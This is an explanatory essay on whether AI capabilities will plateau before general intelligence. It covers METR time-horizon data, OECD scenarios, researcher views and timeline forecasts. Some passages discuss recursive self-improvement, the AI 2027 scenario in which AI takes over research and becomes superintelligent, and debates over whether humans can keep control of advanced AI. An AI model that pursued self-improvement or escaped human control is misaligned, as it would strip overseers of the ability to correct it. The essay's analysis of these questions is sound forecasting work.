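# Forecasting a plateau of useful but non-general AI, and what it would mean for safety

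## What a plateau would mean, and where AI stands at the end of 2026

Artificial intelligence (AI) is on a plateau when the abilities of its most capable systems improve little over a period of years. Firms and households may still adopt those systems more widely during that time. Some forecasters expect AI to plateau before it becomes general, leaving tools that are very good at some kinds of work and poor at others. A general system could learn and perform nearly the full range of human cognitive work, including kinds of task that are new to it. If it does so at about human level or above, it is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), though companies and researchers define the threshold differently. How soon AGI might arrive, if it arrives at all, affects which safety research is urgent and how long governments have to write rules.

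At the end of 2026 the measurements show no plateau. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and have become harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Anyone who predicts a plateau is therefore predicting a break with the present trend, and people use the word for at least four different breaks.

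### Four forecasts that share a name

A plateau in the strict sense means that frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, stop becoming more capable. If the best systems of 2030 can do roughly what the best systems of 2027 could, AI has plateaued. Cheaper models may still catch up with the leaders, and developers may still make their products easier to use.

A slowdown is a weaker claim than a plateau: capability keeps rising, but at a clearly lower rate than before. If some measure of capability doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of more than 100,000 in ten years. If the doubling time stretches to two years, it still grows 32-fold. Plans that assume a plateau would fit that slower decade badly, even though most observers midway through it would probably say that progress had disappointed them.

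Other forecasters expect models to keep improving only on checkable tasks, whose results a computer can verify automatically, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests or a formal mathematical proof. They expect no progress in work that depends on judgment, such as choosing a research direction. In the November measurements, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is some evidence that models are weaker at work that depends on judgment, but it does not establish that they have stopped improving at it, which this forecast requires.

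The last forecast concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, public bodies and households after its invention. Frontier models may improve quickly while organisations take years to adapt their work to them. Productivity statistics could then stay flat while a laboratory's tests show rapid improvement. The gap matters for safety because anyone with access to a model can try to misuse it before the rest of the economy has adopted it.

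### How developers make models more capable

A language model encodes what it has learned in a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, the model processes data, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model does better at a given objective. Training compute is the computing power this uses. In pretraining, the stage developers have used longest, the objective is to predict the next word in an enormous body of text.

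Much of the progress of the past decade came from training larger models on more data with more compute. Researchers found that models improve predictably as all three grow, and they call these regularities scaling laws. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, note that the compute behind frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. They also point out that scaling laws describe past data and do not guarantee future gains. More scaling could keep making models better at predicting text without adding abilities that anyone would pay for, which is one way a plateau could begin.

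In reinforcement learning, developers give a model problems with known answers and reward the reasoning that leads to a correct result, so that the model reasons that way more often. Since 2024 they have used the method on a large scale to teach models to work through problems and to act as agents, AI systems that take a series of actions with tools towards a goal, with little human direction. The method is easiest to apply where answers are easy to verify, as in mathematics and coding. Hobbs and colleagues judge that its gains appear to carry over to other work less well than those of pretraining. If they are right, a period in which most progress came from reinforcement learning would resemble the forecast in which AI improves only on checkable tasks.

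Developers can also use more inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it runs after training. OpenAI began to do this deliberately with its o1 models in 2024. With more compute, a model can write out intermediate steps, check them and start again, which helps it solve hard problems. The extra compute adds to the cost of every use.

Algorithms have also improved. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A strict plateau would therefore require the gains from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference all to stop, or the money for them to run out, with no new method to take their place.

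### The logistic curve

Forecasters who expect a plateau often draw progress as an S-curve, which starts out exponential, bends, and flattens towards a ceiling. The usual mathematical form is the logistic curve:

$$f(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Here *f(t)* is the level of capability at time *t*. The curve approaches the ceiling *L* but never exceeds it. It reaches half of *L* at the midpoint *t*₀, which is also the inflection point, where growth starts to slow. The steepness *k* determines how fast the curve rises. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost exponential, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/*k*.

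A ceiling is hard for forecasters to detect early. On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate is *k*(1 − *f*/*L*), where *k* is the initial rate, *f* the current level and *L* the ceiling. A technology at a tenth of its ceiling is still growing at nine-tenths of its original rate. If it began by doubling every seven months, it now doubles about every 7.8 months, and ordinary measurement noise easily hides that change. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has halved and the slowdown is plain, but only one more doubling remains. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a related reason for not fitting a logistic curve to METR's data: when only the left-hand side of the curve is available, small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings.

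### The time horizon

Those data are time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs for the task. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

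METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records their times, and it relies on estimates for the rest. AI agents then attempt each task several times. For every model, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success *p* to the length of the task *d*:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log d)}}$$

This is the logistic curve again, but its ceiling is fixed at 1 because a probability cannot go higher, and it slopes downwards because longer tasks are harder. Its midpoint *h* is the 50% time horizon, and the slope *β* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes in METR's original measurements and an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes. Those two figures imply a slope of roughly 0.83, at which the model would still complete about a quarter of tasks that take an expert nine hours. Success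 therefore declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the time horizon.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. The people used for comparison are like new hires or freelance contractors who don't know the project, and an experienced employee would often be quicker. METR's established task suite consists mainly of self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. A rising time horizon is therefore good evidence against a strict plateau on checkable tasks, but weak evidence about anything else.

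Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor does not always take the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the models barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The individual horizon estimates are also rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

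### What the OECD means by a stall

Hobbs and colleagues offer the fullest description of a plateau to come from an official body. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published their working paper in February 2026. The paper gives its authors' opinions, not the OECD's official position, but the OECD notes that it contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

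The paper sets out four scenarios for 2030, based on evidence up to October 2025, but assigns them no probabilities. The experts consulted mostly expected something between the two middle scenarios, but they had little confidence in their predictions, and some thought a stall plausible.

The paper describes each future using nine OECD indicators of capability. Five concern mental work: language, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (monitoring and correcting one's own reasoning), and learning and memory. The other four cover social interaction, vision, handling objects, and robots acting on their own in natural surroundings. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The authors also project a time horizon for software tasks, at 50% success.

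| Scenario | Assumption about the software time horizon | Horizon in mid-2030 | Change in the nine indicators from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Stops at double the 2025 level | 4 hours | About zero on all nine |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days | One level at most |
| Progress Continues | Keeps doubling every seven months | 24 days | One or two levels |
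| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | More than a month | Two or three levels |

The table uses 24-hour days, since the authors count a month as 43,830 minutes. Two days therefore means about 48 hours of expert work, more than an ordinary working week.

In the Progress Stalls scenario, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They know a great deal but still make things up. They can handle short, clearly defined tasks, but they need detailed instructions and review, and they lose track of what they are doing in longer work. Their memory amounts to keeping notes. Companies continue to build applications on them, so AI use keeps spreading even though the best systems barely improve. Hobbs and colleagues name several possible causes, including technical limits, a collapse in investment, public caution and government policy. They also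 give reasons to doubt the scenario, mainly that some useful new algorithms are likely to emerge within five years and that even disappointing returns to scaling would probably bring small improvements.

Two variants allow slightly more progress. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", reinforcement learning makes systems better at particular problems such as coding and theorem proving, and problem solving rises from level 2 to level 3. The skill does not generalize beyond the training data, and the systems cannot chain tasks together toward a larger goal. This scenario matches the forecast that AI will improve only on checkable tasks. In "Simple AI Agents", metacognition rises by one level instead. Systems become better at noticing which details matter and whether they are making progress, so they can reliably carry out simple computer errands and can also do harder jobs in fields with plenty of training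 data, such as software engineering. They remain weak at original thinking and at social or real-world problems.

### How events overtook the stall scenario

The software figure can be checked directly. Hobbs and colleagues doubled GPT-5's 137 minutes to get 274 minutes, or just over four and a half hours, which their scenario lists as 4 hours. They said models would reach that level in only about six months on the existing trend. In a stall, the figure would then stay flat until 2030.

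Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed this bar before the paper came out. METR added the model to its list in December 2025 with a horizon of 289 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) remeasured a number of models on a larger set of tasks and put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. But METR also raised its estimate for GPT-5 to 214 minutes, and a fair comparison has to double this new figure. That raises the bar to 428 minutes, just over seven hours. Opus 4.5 falls short of it.

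Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, did not. METR published an estimate for it in February 2026, and a March analysis (METR, 2026) put its horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes. That is about three times the scenario's figure for 2030 and well above the stricter bar. The estimate is imprecise, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, the horizon dropped to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost exactly double GPT-5's. We can be confident that frontier models had passed 4 hours by February 2026, since even the bottom of the interval is above that. They had probably also more than doubled GPT-5's horizon on equal terms, but this is less certain.

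The speed of the change also does not look like the beginning of a stall, even on the lower estimate for Opus 4.6. If frontier models had started from 214 minutes and doubled every seven months, as in Progress Continues, they would have reached twelve hours about a year after GPT-5. Opus 4.6 reached it in a little over six months. On the lower estimate of 7 hours and 11 minutes, it was roughly on that scenario's schedule.

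None of this rules out a later plateau. Hobbs and colleagues allow that AI could advance rapidly through 2027 and then level off. But the level of capability in their stall scenario is now out of date. A plateau that began now would hold AI at the level of late 2026, with systems already far stronger than those in the scenario, so it would not mean ten more years of the chatbots of 2025.

Frontier models now work as agents on software problems that take a skilled person more than a working day. METR's old tasks have become too short to measure the best of these models. In May it marked any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable, and in November it added much longer tasks. AI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as Hobbs and colleagues record. Frontier models also speed up the development of their successors. Mowshowitz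 (2026) summarises METR's November study of Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems). The study estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI's contribution to the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

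The same systems can handle only shorter tasks in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap does not affect the comparison with the stall scenario, because the 4-hour and 12-hour figures both come from METR's tests. But it does mean a plateau starting today would be high and very uneven, with agents that can finish a well-specified program on their own but still need close direction on a messy research project.

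## The case that AI will level off or spread slowly

Agents that can finish a long program but struggle with a messy research project are consistent with two different forecasts. Some researchers think language models lack an ability that general AI requires and that more training of the same kind will not supply. Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever, François Chollet, Gary Marcus and Steven Byrnes each hold a version of this view, though they disagree about what is missing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades even if models keep improving quickly, because people and institutions need that long to put any powerful technology to use. They make no claim about a ceiling on what AI can do.

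### What language models might be missing

LeCun, who pioneered the neural networks behind modern image recognition, dismissed the idea that language models would reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS" in an April lecture (Brown University, 2026). He thinks AI needs world models, which predict how a situation will change if the system takes a particular action. A system with a world model can plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions and picking the one that best serves its goal. In his view, a world model has to learn from noisy data such as video, audio and scientific measurements, which developers of language models tend to ignore. A talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* lists further requirements, including lasting memory, planning at several levels of detail, and safety that comes from a system's design instead of later fine-tuning.

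LeCun accepts that current models are useful. At a summit in 2026, he said they can pass the bar exam and write code but are useless on "real signals" such as industrial video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that language models have a market but will "absolutely" not lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun has a financial stake in this conclusion because he co-founded AMI Labs to build an alternative, and Gamble's investment firm backs the company. If LeCun is right about language models, the more than $1 billion that AMI Labs has raised makes a long plateau less likely, because it is already funding work on a replacement.

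Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now at his own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks the weakness is in how models learn. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why a model can do well on very hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, and then bring back the first when told about the second. Developers choose the problems for reinforcement learning, and Sutskever suspects they often do so with public tests in mind. If the resulting skills don't carry over well to other tasks, a model will look much better on tests than in use.

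Sutskever thinks AI models are an extreme case of a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. He compared this student with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career.

People also need far less practice than AI models. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain that, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years, but it can hardly explain how quickly people learn mathematics and programming, which are recent inventions. Sutskever concludes that people probably have a better learning algorithm, and that the existence of people proves such an algorithm is possible.

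Sutskever thinks it would help to use a value function, an estimate of how well a task is going before it is finished. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before its answer is graded, and it learns nothing until then. A value function could give it earlier feedback, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. But Sutskever expects value functions only to make training more efficient, and he declined to describe his ideas about the deeper problem of generalization.

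Models also lack a good way to keep learning once they are in use. People start most jobs without the knowledge they need and learn it as they work. Sutskever imagines a future system as a very bright 15-year-old who knows little at first but could train as a programmer or a doctor.

Some readers took the interview as an announcement that scaling was over. Within days Sutskever clarified that current methods will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). So he does not predict a plateau in the strict sense. He expects AI that learns like a person within five to twenty years. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that SSI had raised $7 billion by August 2026 and might soon show its first product.

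Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills on unfamiliar tasks, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*. By this definition, a model that has practised on a million geometry problems and solves the next one has shown skill but not much intelligence. Chollet wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". In March 2026 he launched ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents must explore simple but unfamiliar environments. People can master it but most AI systems cannot, according to Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*.

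Chollet does not expect the limit to last long. According to a machine-generated summary of a talk, published by Summify, he predicted AGI by 2030. According to the same summary, he thinks coding agents succeed largely because automatic tests show whether their code works, and not necessarily because they have become better at handling novelty. He prefers program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that explains the examples it has seen. A machine-generated summary is weak evidence of his exact words, but the date suggests that someone can believe today's methods have a ceiling and still expect AGI within a few years.

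Marcus, a cognitive scientist, favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules like those of algebra or ordinary software. He made the boldest forecast of the group in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), where he wrote that generative AI "will soon flame out", though it would not disappear completely. In *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), he described reasoning models as the latest attempt to rescue language models from their inherent limits.

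More than two years after Marcus's 2024 forecast, generative AI has not flamed out, and he has conceded some points. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), he called Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code "genuinely impressive", though still too error-prone to trust and "obviously not AGI". A month later, an OpenAI model disproved a belief mathematicians had held for nearly 80 years about how to arrange points in a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026), Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" but told readers to check the fine print. His remaining claim is about reliability and breadth, and it is much easier to defend than the forecast.

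### Byrnes on what comes after language models

Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would work like the human brain, expects large language models to level off before they can transform the world, but he is no less worried about AI because of this. In 2023 he called people who hold this view "LLM plateau-ists" and counted himself among them. He keeps most of his reasons private because he fears they could help someone build dangerous AI sooner. One reason he gives is that people can break a large goal into smaller ones and rearrange them as circumstances change, something researchers have tried for decades to make machines do well. He also thinks reinforcement learning is much more central to human thought than to the training of language models.

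Byrnes expects someone to find the missing algorithms eventually. He thinks the result will probably be a system that learns a model of the world and relies heavily on reinforcement learning to act in it. In his view, systems are generally less safe the more they depend on reinforcement learning rather than on learning to predict data, so he would be slightly less worried if he thought language models could become general AI.

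He also takes little comfort from the delay, because he thinks ten or twenty years is ample time to invent a new technique, refine it and scale it up. He estimates that the human brain performs fewer calculations per second than a single good graphics processor, so the new algorithm might need no more computing power than GPT-4 did, and possibly far less. If so, the processors that companies buy for language models would be an overhang, a stock of resources that makes later progress abrupt, and the plateau could end with very little warning.

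In June 2026 Byrnes wrote that he regretted the word "plateau", and he compared language models to the chess program Stockfish instead. Each version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, but no version will ever take over the world. On an exam that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, Stockfish would level off at 50% while its chess kept improving. In the same way, language models might keep getting better at some things but always be bad at others that matter a great deal.

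This version fits the evidence of 2026 much better, since rapid gains in mathematics and coding no longer count against it. It is also harder to refute. Unless Byrnes says in advance which abilities language models will not gain, he can count almost any new achievement as something they were always going to learn.

### Replies to the ceiling argument

Recent results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot reason beyond their training data. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Willison (2026) quotes Knuth as saying he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI and praising a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving". Together with the result on unit distances, this rules out the broadest form of the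 ceiling view, at least in mathematics. Chollet and Sutskever ask how much practice a model needs to learn a skill and whether that skill carries over to fields where answers cannot be checked automatically, and these results do not settle either question.

Developers might also get around poor generalization by training on more kinds of work. Patel suggested to Sutskever that a model which wins coding contests but lacks good judgment could train in a wider range of environments. Sutskever replied, using his example of the two students, that a model drilled on every contest problem will not necessarily do well at anything else. His reply explains why the approach is expensive, but doesn't show that it must fail. If developers can afford to cover most of the work that people pay for, AI could do much of that work without learning as efficiently as a person. The approach would fail on new jobs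 and on jobs that every firm does differently.

Critics also complain that they cannot examine some of these arguments. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults Sutskever for predicting human-like learners without offering evidence or engineering principles. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to Byrnes. Sutskever withholds details for commercial reasons and Byrnes for safety reasons, but outsiders can give little weight to an argument they cannot read. LeCun's and Chollet's arguments are easier to examine, because LeCun is building what he says is missing and Chollet has published tests for it.

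Another objection, raised by readers of Byrnes's 2023 argument, is that language models could speed up the search for their own replacement even if they are a dead end themselves. Byrnes replied that he put AI research assistants in the same class as everyday tools such as programming libraries. That comparison now seems to understate AI's effect, since METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's contribution. AI that is good at coding and experiments might not find a new learning algorithm, but it lets researchers try many more candidates, which would probably shorten any plateau.

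### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will affect society through the same slow process as electricity and the internet did, and that it will remain a tool under human control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor.

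The process begins with invention, the development of methods such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, and diffusion spreads the products through society. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, illustrates the stages with software. The language model comes first, then a code editor built on it, then individuals who use the editor to make simple apps. Habits and organisations adapt only after that, perhaps to a world in which everybody has highly personalised software. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention does not remove the later limits. Factories, for instance, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it.

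Invention makes some products easier to build. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "ladder of generality", on which each new method reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, needed little more than the rules of chess and a few hours of playing against itself to surpass every human player. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road until the previous rollout had gone well.

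Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever mistakes do serious harm or the necessary knowledge isn't written down. Much of what an organisation knows exists only in the habits of its staff, and privacy rules limit what it can share with an AI company. Each sector, and sometimes each firm, has to go through the loop separately. Sutskever would agree that AI must learn on the job, but he thinks the obstacle is in the model itself. Because Narayanan and Kapoor place much of it outside the model, they would expect even an AI that learned perfectly to have to wait for the experience it needs.

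These delays don't show up in benchmark scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving. Preparing a legal filing takes judgment, and reasonable lawyers disagree about what makes a good one. More generally, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble professional work. In February 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and other researchers proposed that developers report an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

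High-stakes uses change most slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 applications that use machine learning to predict how people will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. Some of the complex models that organisations did adopt failed badly. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. These examples are good evidence about medicine, insurance and the courts, but weaker evidence about ordinary office work, where errors do less harm and fewer rules apply.

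Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a future in which people and organisations still control AI far more advanced than today's, and supervising it makes up a growing share of human work. They think people's abilities depend more on their tools than on their biology, so better AI makes people more capable too. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

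*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, an agent with no access to a bank's payment system cannot move the bank's money, however clever it becomes. The guide concludes that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, and that doing so does not seem "particularly hard".

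Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if capabilities "continue to advance rapidly". When GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, interest in their essay surged, but they said these new readers had misunderstood it. By the same logic, they said, a breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view.

### The critics and the authors' answers

The best-known reply came from Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. He was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had written so little about recursive self-improvement. They answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because it cannot remove the outside obstacles to building and using powerful systems, and that AI was nowhere close to self-improvement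 anyway. The second claim has become hard to defend, because AI's contribution to research at Anthropic, though short of full self-improvement, is too large for "nowhere close". Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

Alexander also argued that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had meant skilled teams with data and simple computer tools, and that such teams already achieve most of the accuracy the available information allows. Forecasting contests can settle this disagreement more directly than theory.

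Other critics accept the economic half of the argument and reject the rest. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed that the labour market so far looks normal, but he worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and dangerous abilities that developers do not anticipate. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter that they had never relied on slow diffusion to contain misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, base their case about misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society prepares. Their case for slow adoption therefore does not show how dangerous AI is.

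Some critics object to calling AI a tool at all. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about benchmarks and diffusion but doubts that people can control advanced AI without technical breakthroughs. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* responds to an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives handing most big decisions to AI. The post argues that such a system would have to think about as generally as a person, and questions whether that would be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded in 2025 that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they kept "normal" to contrast their view with that of people who treat AI as a new kind of being. The objection also concerns human control, because people have little control over an AI if they always follow its advice.

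Narayanan and Kapoor have amended their framework in follow-up essays and are expanding it into a book for 2027. They now admit they were wrong to attribute the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast mainly to a cognitive bias. New abilities reach users at once, so people must constantly decide whether to use them, and this has probably sped up diffusion slightly. In November 2025 they joined forecasters from the *AI 2027* project in a statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*. Both sides agreed that AI could still be failing at routine tasks in 2029 while having an economic effect on the scale of the internet. They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. This is more cautious in tone than the remark that control does not seem hard.

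They have also made a concession about agents. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had published neither the code nor the logs. Even so, they accepted the experiment as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods without getting stuck. This is a small concession for a theory about diffusion, though it would be a much larger one for anyone who had said that language models could not manage long tasks.

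### Observations that would separate the two views

Both views predict slow productivity growth, so seeing it would not help us decide which is right. More success in mathematics and coding would not help either, because Byrnes, Chollet and Sutskever now all allow for that. Other observations would favour one view over the other.

| Observation | Technical ceiling | AI as normal technology |
|---|---|---|
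| Language models keep failing at unfamiliar kinds of task despite far more training | Predicted | No prediction |
| An agent built on a language model learns a new job about as fast as a new employee | Contradicted | Compatible, if firms still take years to use it widely |
| A different kind of AI overtakes language models at general work | Predicted by LeCun and Byrnes | No prediction |
| Models become general, but most industries need decades to reorganise | Contradicted if they are language models | Predicted |
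| AI replaces most workers in several large industries within a few years | Contradicted if language models do it | Contradicted |
| AI clearly beats trained teams at forecasting world events | No clear prediction | Contradicted |

The second row depends on what counts as a language model. Today's agents already combine one with reinforcement learning, notes that serve as memory, and other software. If developers add a component that lets an agent keep learning, LeCun and Marcus could say the old approach had failed, while their opponents could say it had only needed an extension. For safety, this label matters less than when developers get past the ceiling. If they do so in 2028, there would be almost no plateau to plan for.

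## The case that progress will continue, or slow only after about 2030

Many forecasters expect general AI within a few years, which would leave little time for a plateau. Some of them see nothing that would stop progress before then. Others argue that companies cannot keep increasing computing power and research staff at today's rate much beyond 2030, so AI progress will slow unless AI itself can sustain it by then.

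### Why some forecasters see no wall ahead

People have often predicted that AI was about to stop improving, and new methods have repeatedly kept it advancing. Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025, updated October 2026) describes several cases. He wrote it for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and urges people to work on risks from AI. In 2022, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. Within months, GPT-3.5 could fairly consistently answer that the object would move. In 2024, many observers thought progress was stalling because larger pretraining runs seemed to bring smaller gains, just as reinforcement learning on reasoning was beginning to succeed. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said useful agents were a decade away. Two months later, he tried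 some new ones and wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession.

Todd thinks this happened because researchers look for a new method when they notice the current one bringing diminishing returns. He counts a new driver of progress every one or two years, and a more fundamental advance about every ten years. His examples of fundamental advances are deep learning and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

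In a July 2026 essay, Scott Alexander considered the more pessimistic possibility that AI will have to wait for a new paradigm. The leading companies are mostly content to scale up what already works. If scaling stopped producing gains, they could all switch to searching for something new at the same time. That search would involve far more people and computing power than earlier ones, so the wait may be shorter than past ones suggest.

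A rough calculation shows how much depends on the kind of advance that is missing. If advances arrive at random, on average once every *m* years, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is

$$P(\text{none})=e^{-T/m}$$

The chance of a ten-year gap is under 1% for the smaller kind of advance (*m* = 2) and 37% for the fundamental kind (*m* = 10). If a larger search doubled the rate of fundamental advances, the 37% would fall to 14%. Byrnes and LeCun think AI needs a fundamental advance. If they are right, a ten-year wait is quite possible even on Todd's count, and the wait would be longer still if the first such advance turned out to be the wrong one.

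Alexander's argument also depends on continued investment. Investors pay for much of today's research because they expect models to keep improving. If scaling visibly failed, some of them would probably stop investing just as the companies needed to pay for a broader search.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has the most detailed forecasts on this side of the debate. It uses three milestones:

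- An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
- With a superhuman AI researcher, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the group's version of AGI.

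In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's forecast takes two and a half years to go from 10% to 50%, and then four decades to reach 90%.

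Their favourite method is simple enough to check by hand. It starts from coding uplift, the factor *u* by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and assumes that *u* − 1 grows exponentially. The time until uplift reaches a target *U* is then

$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

where *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. That makes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of two years, the same formula gives early 2035.

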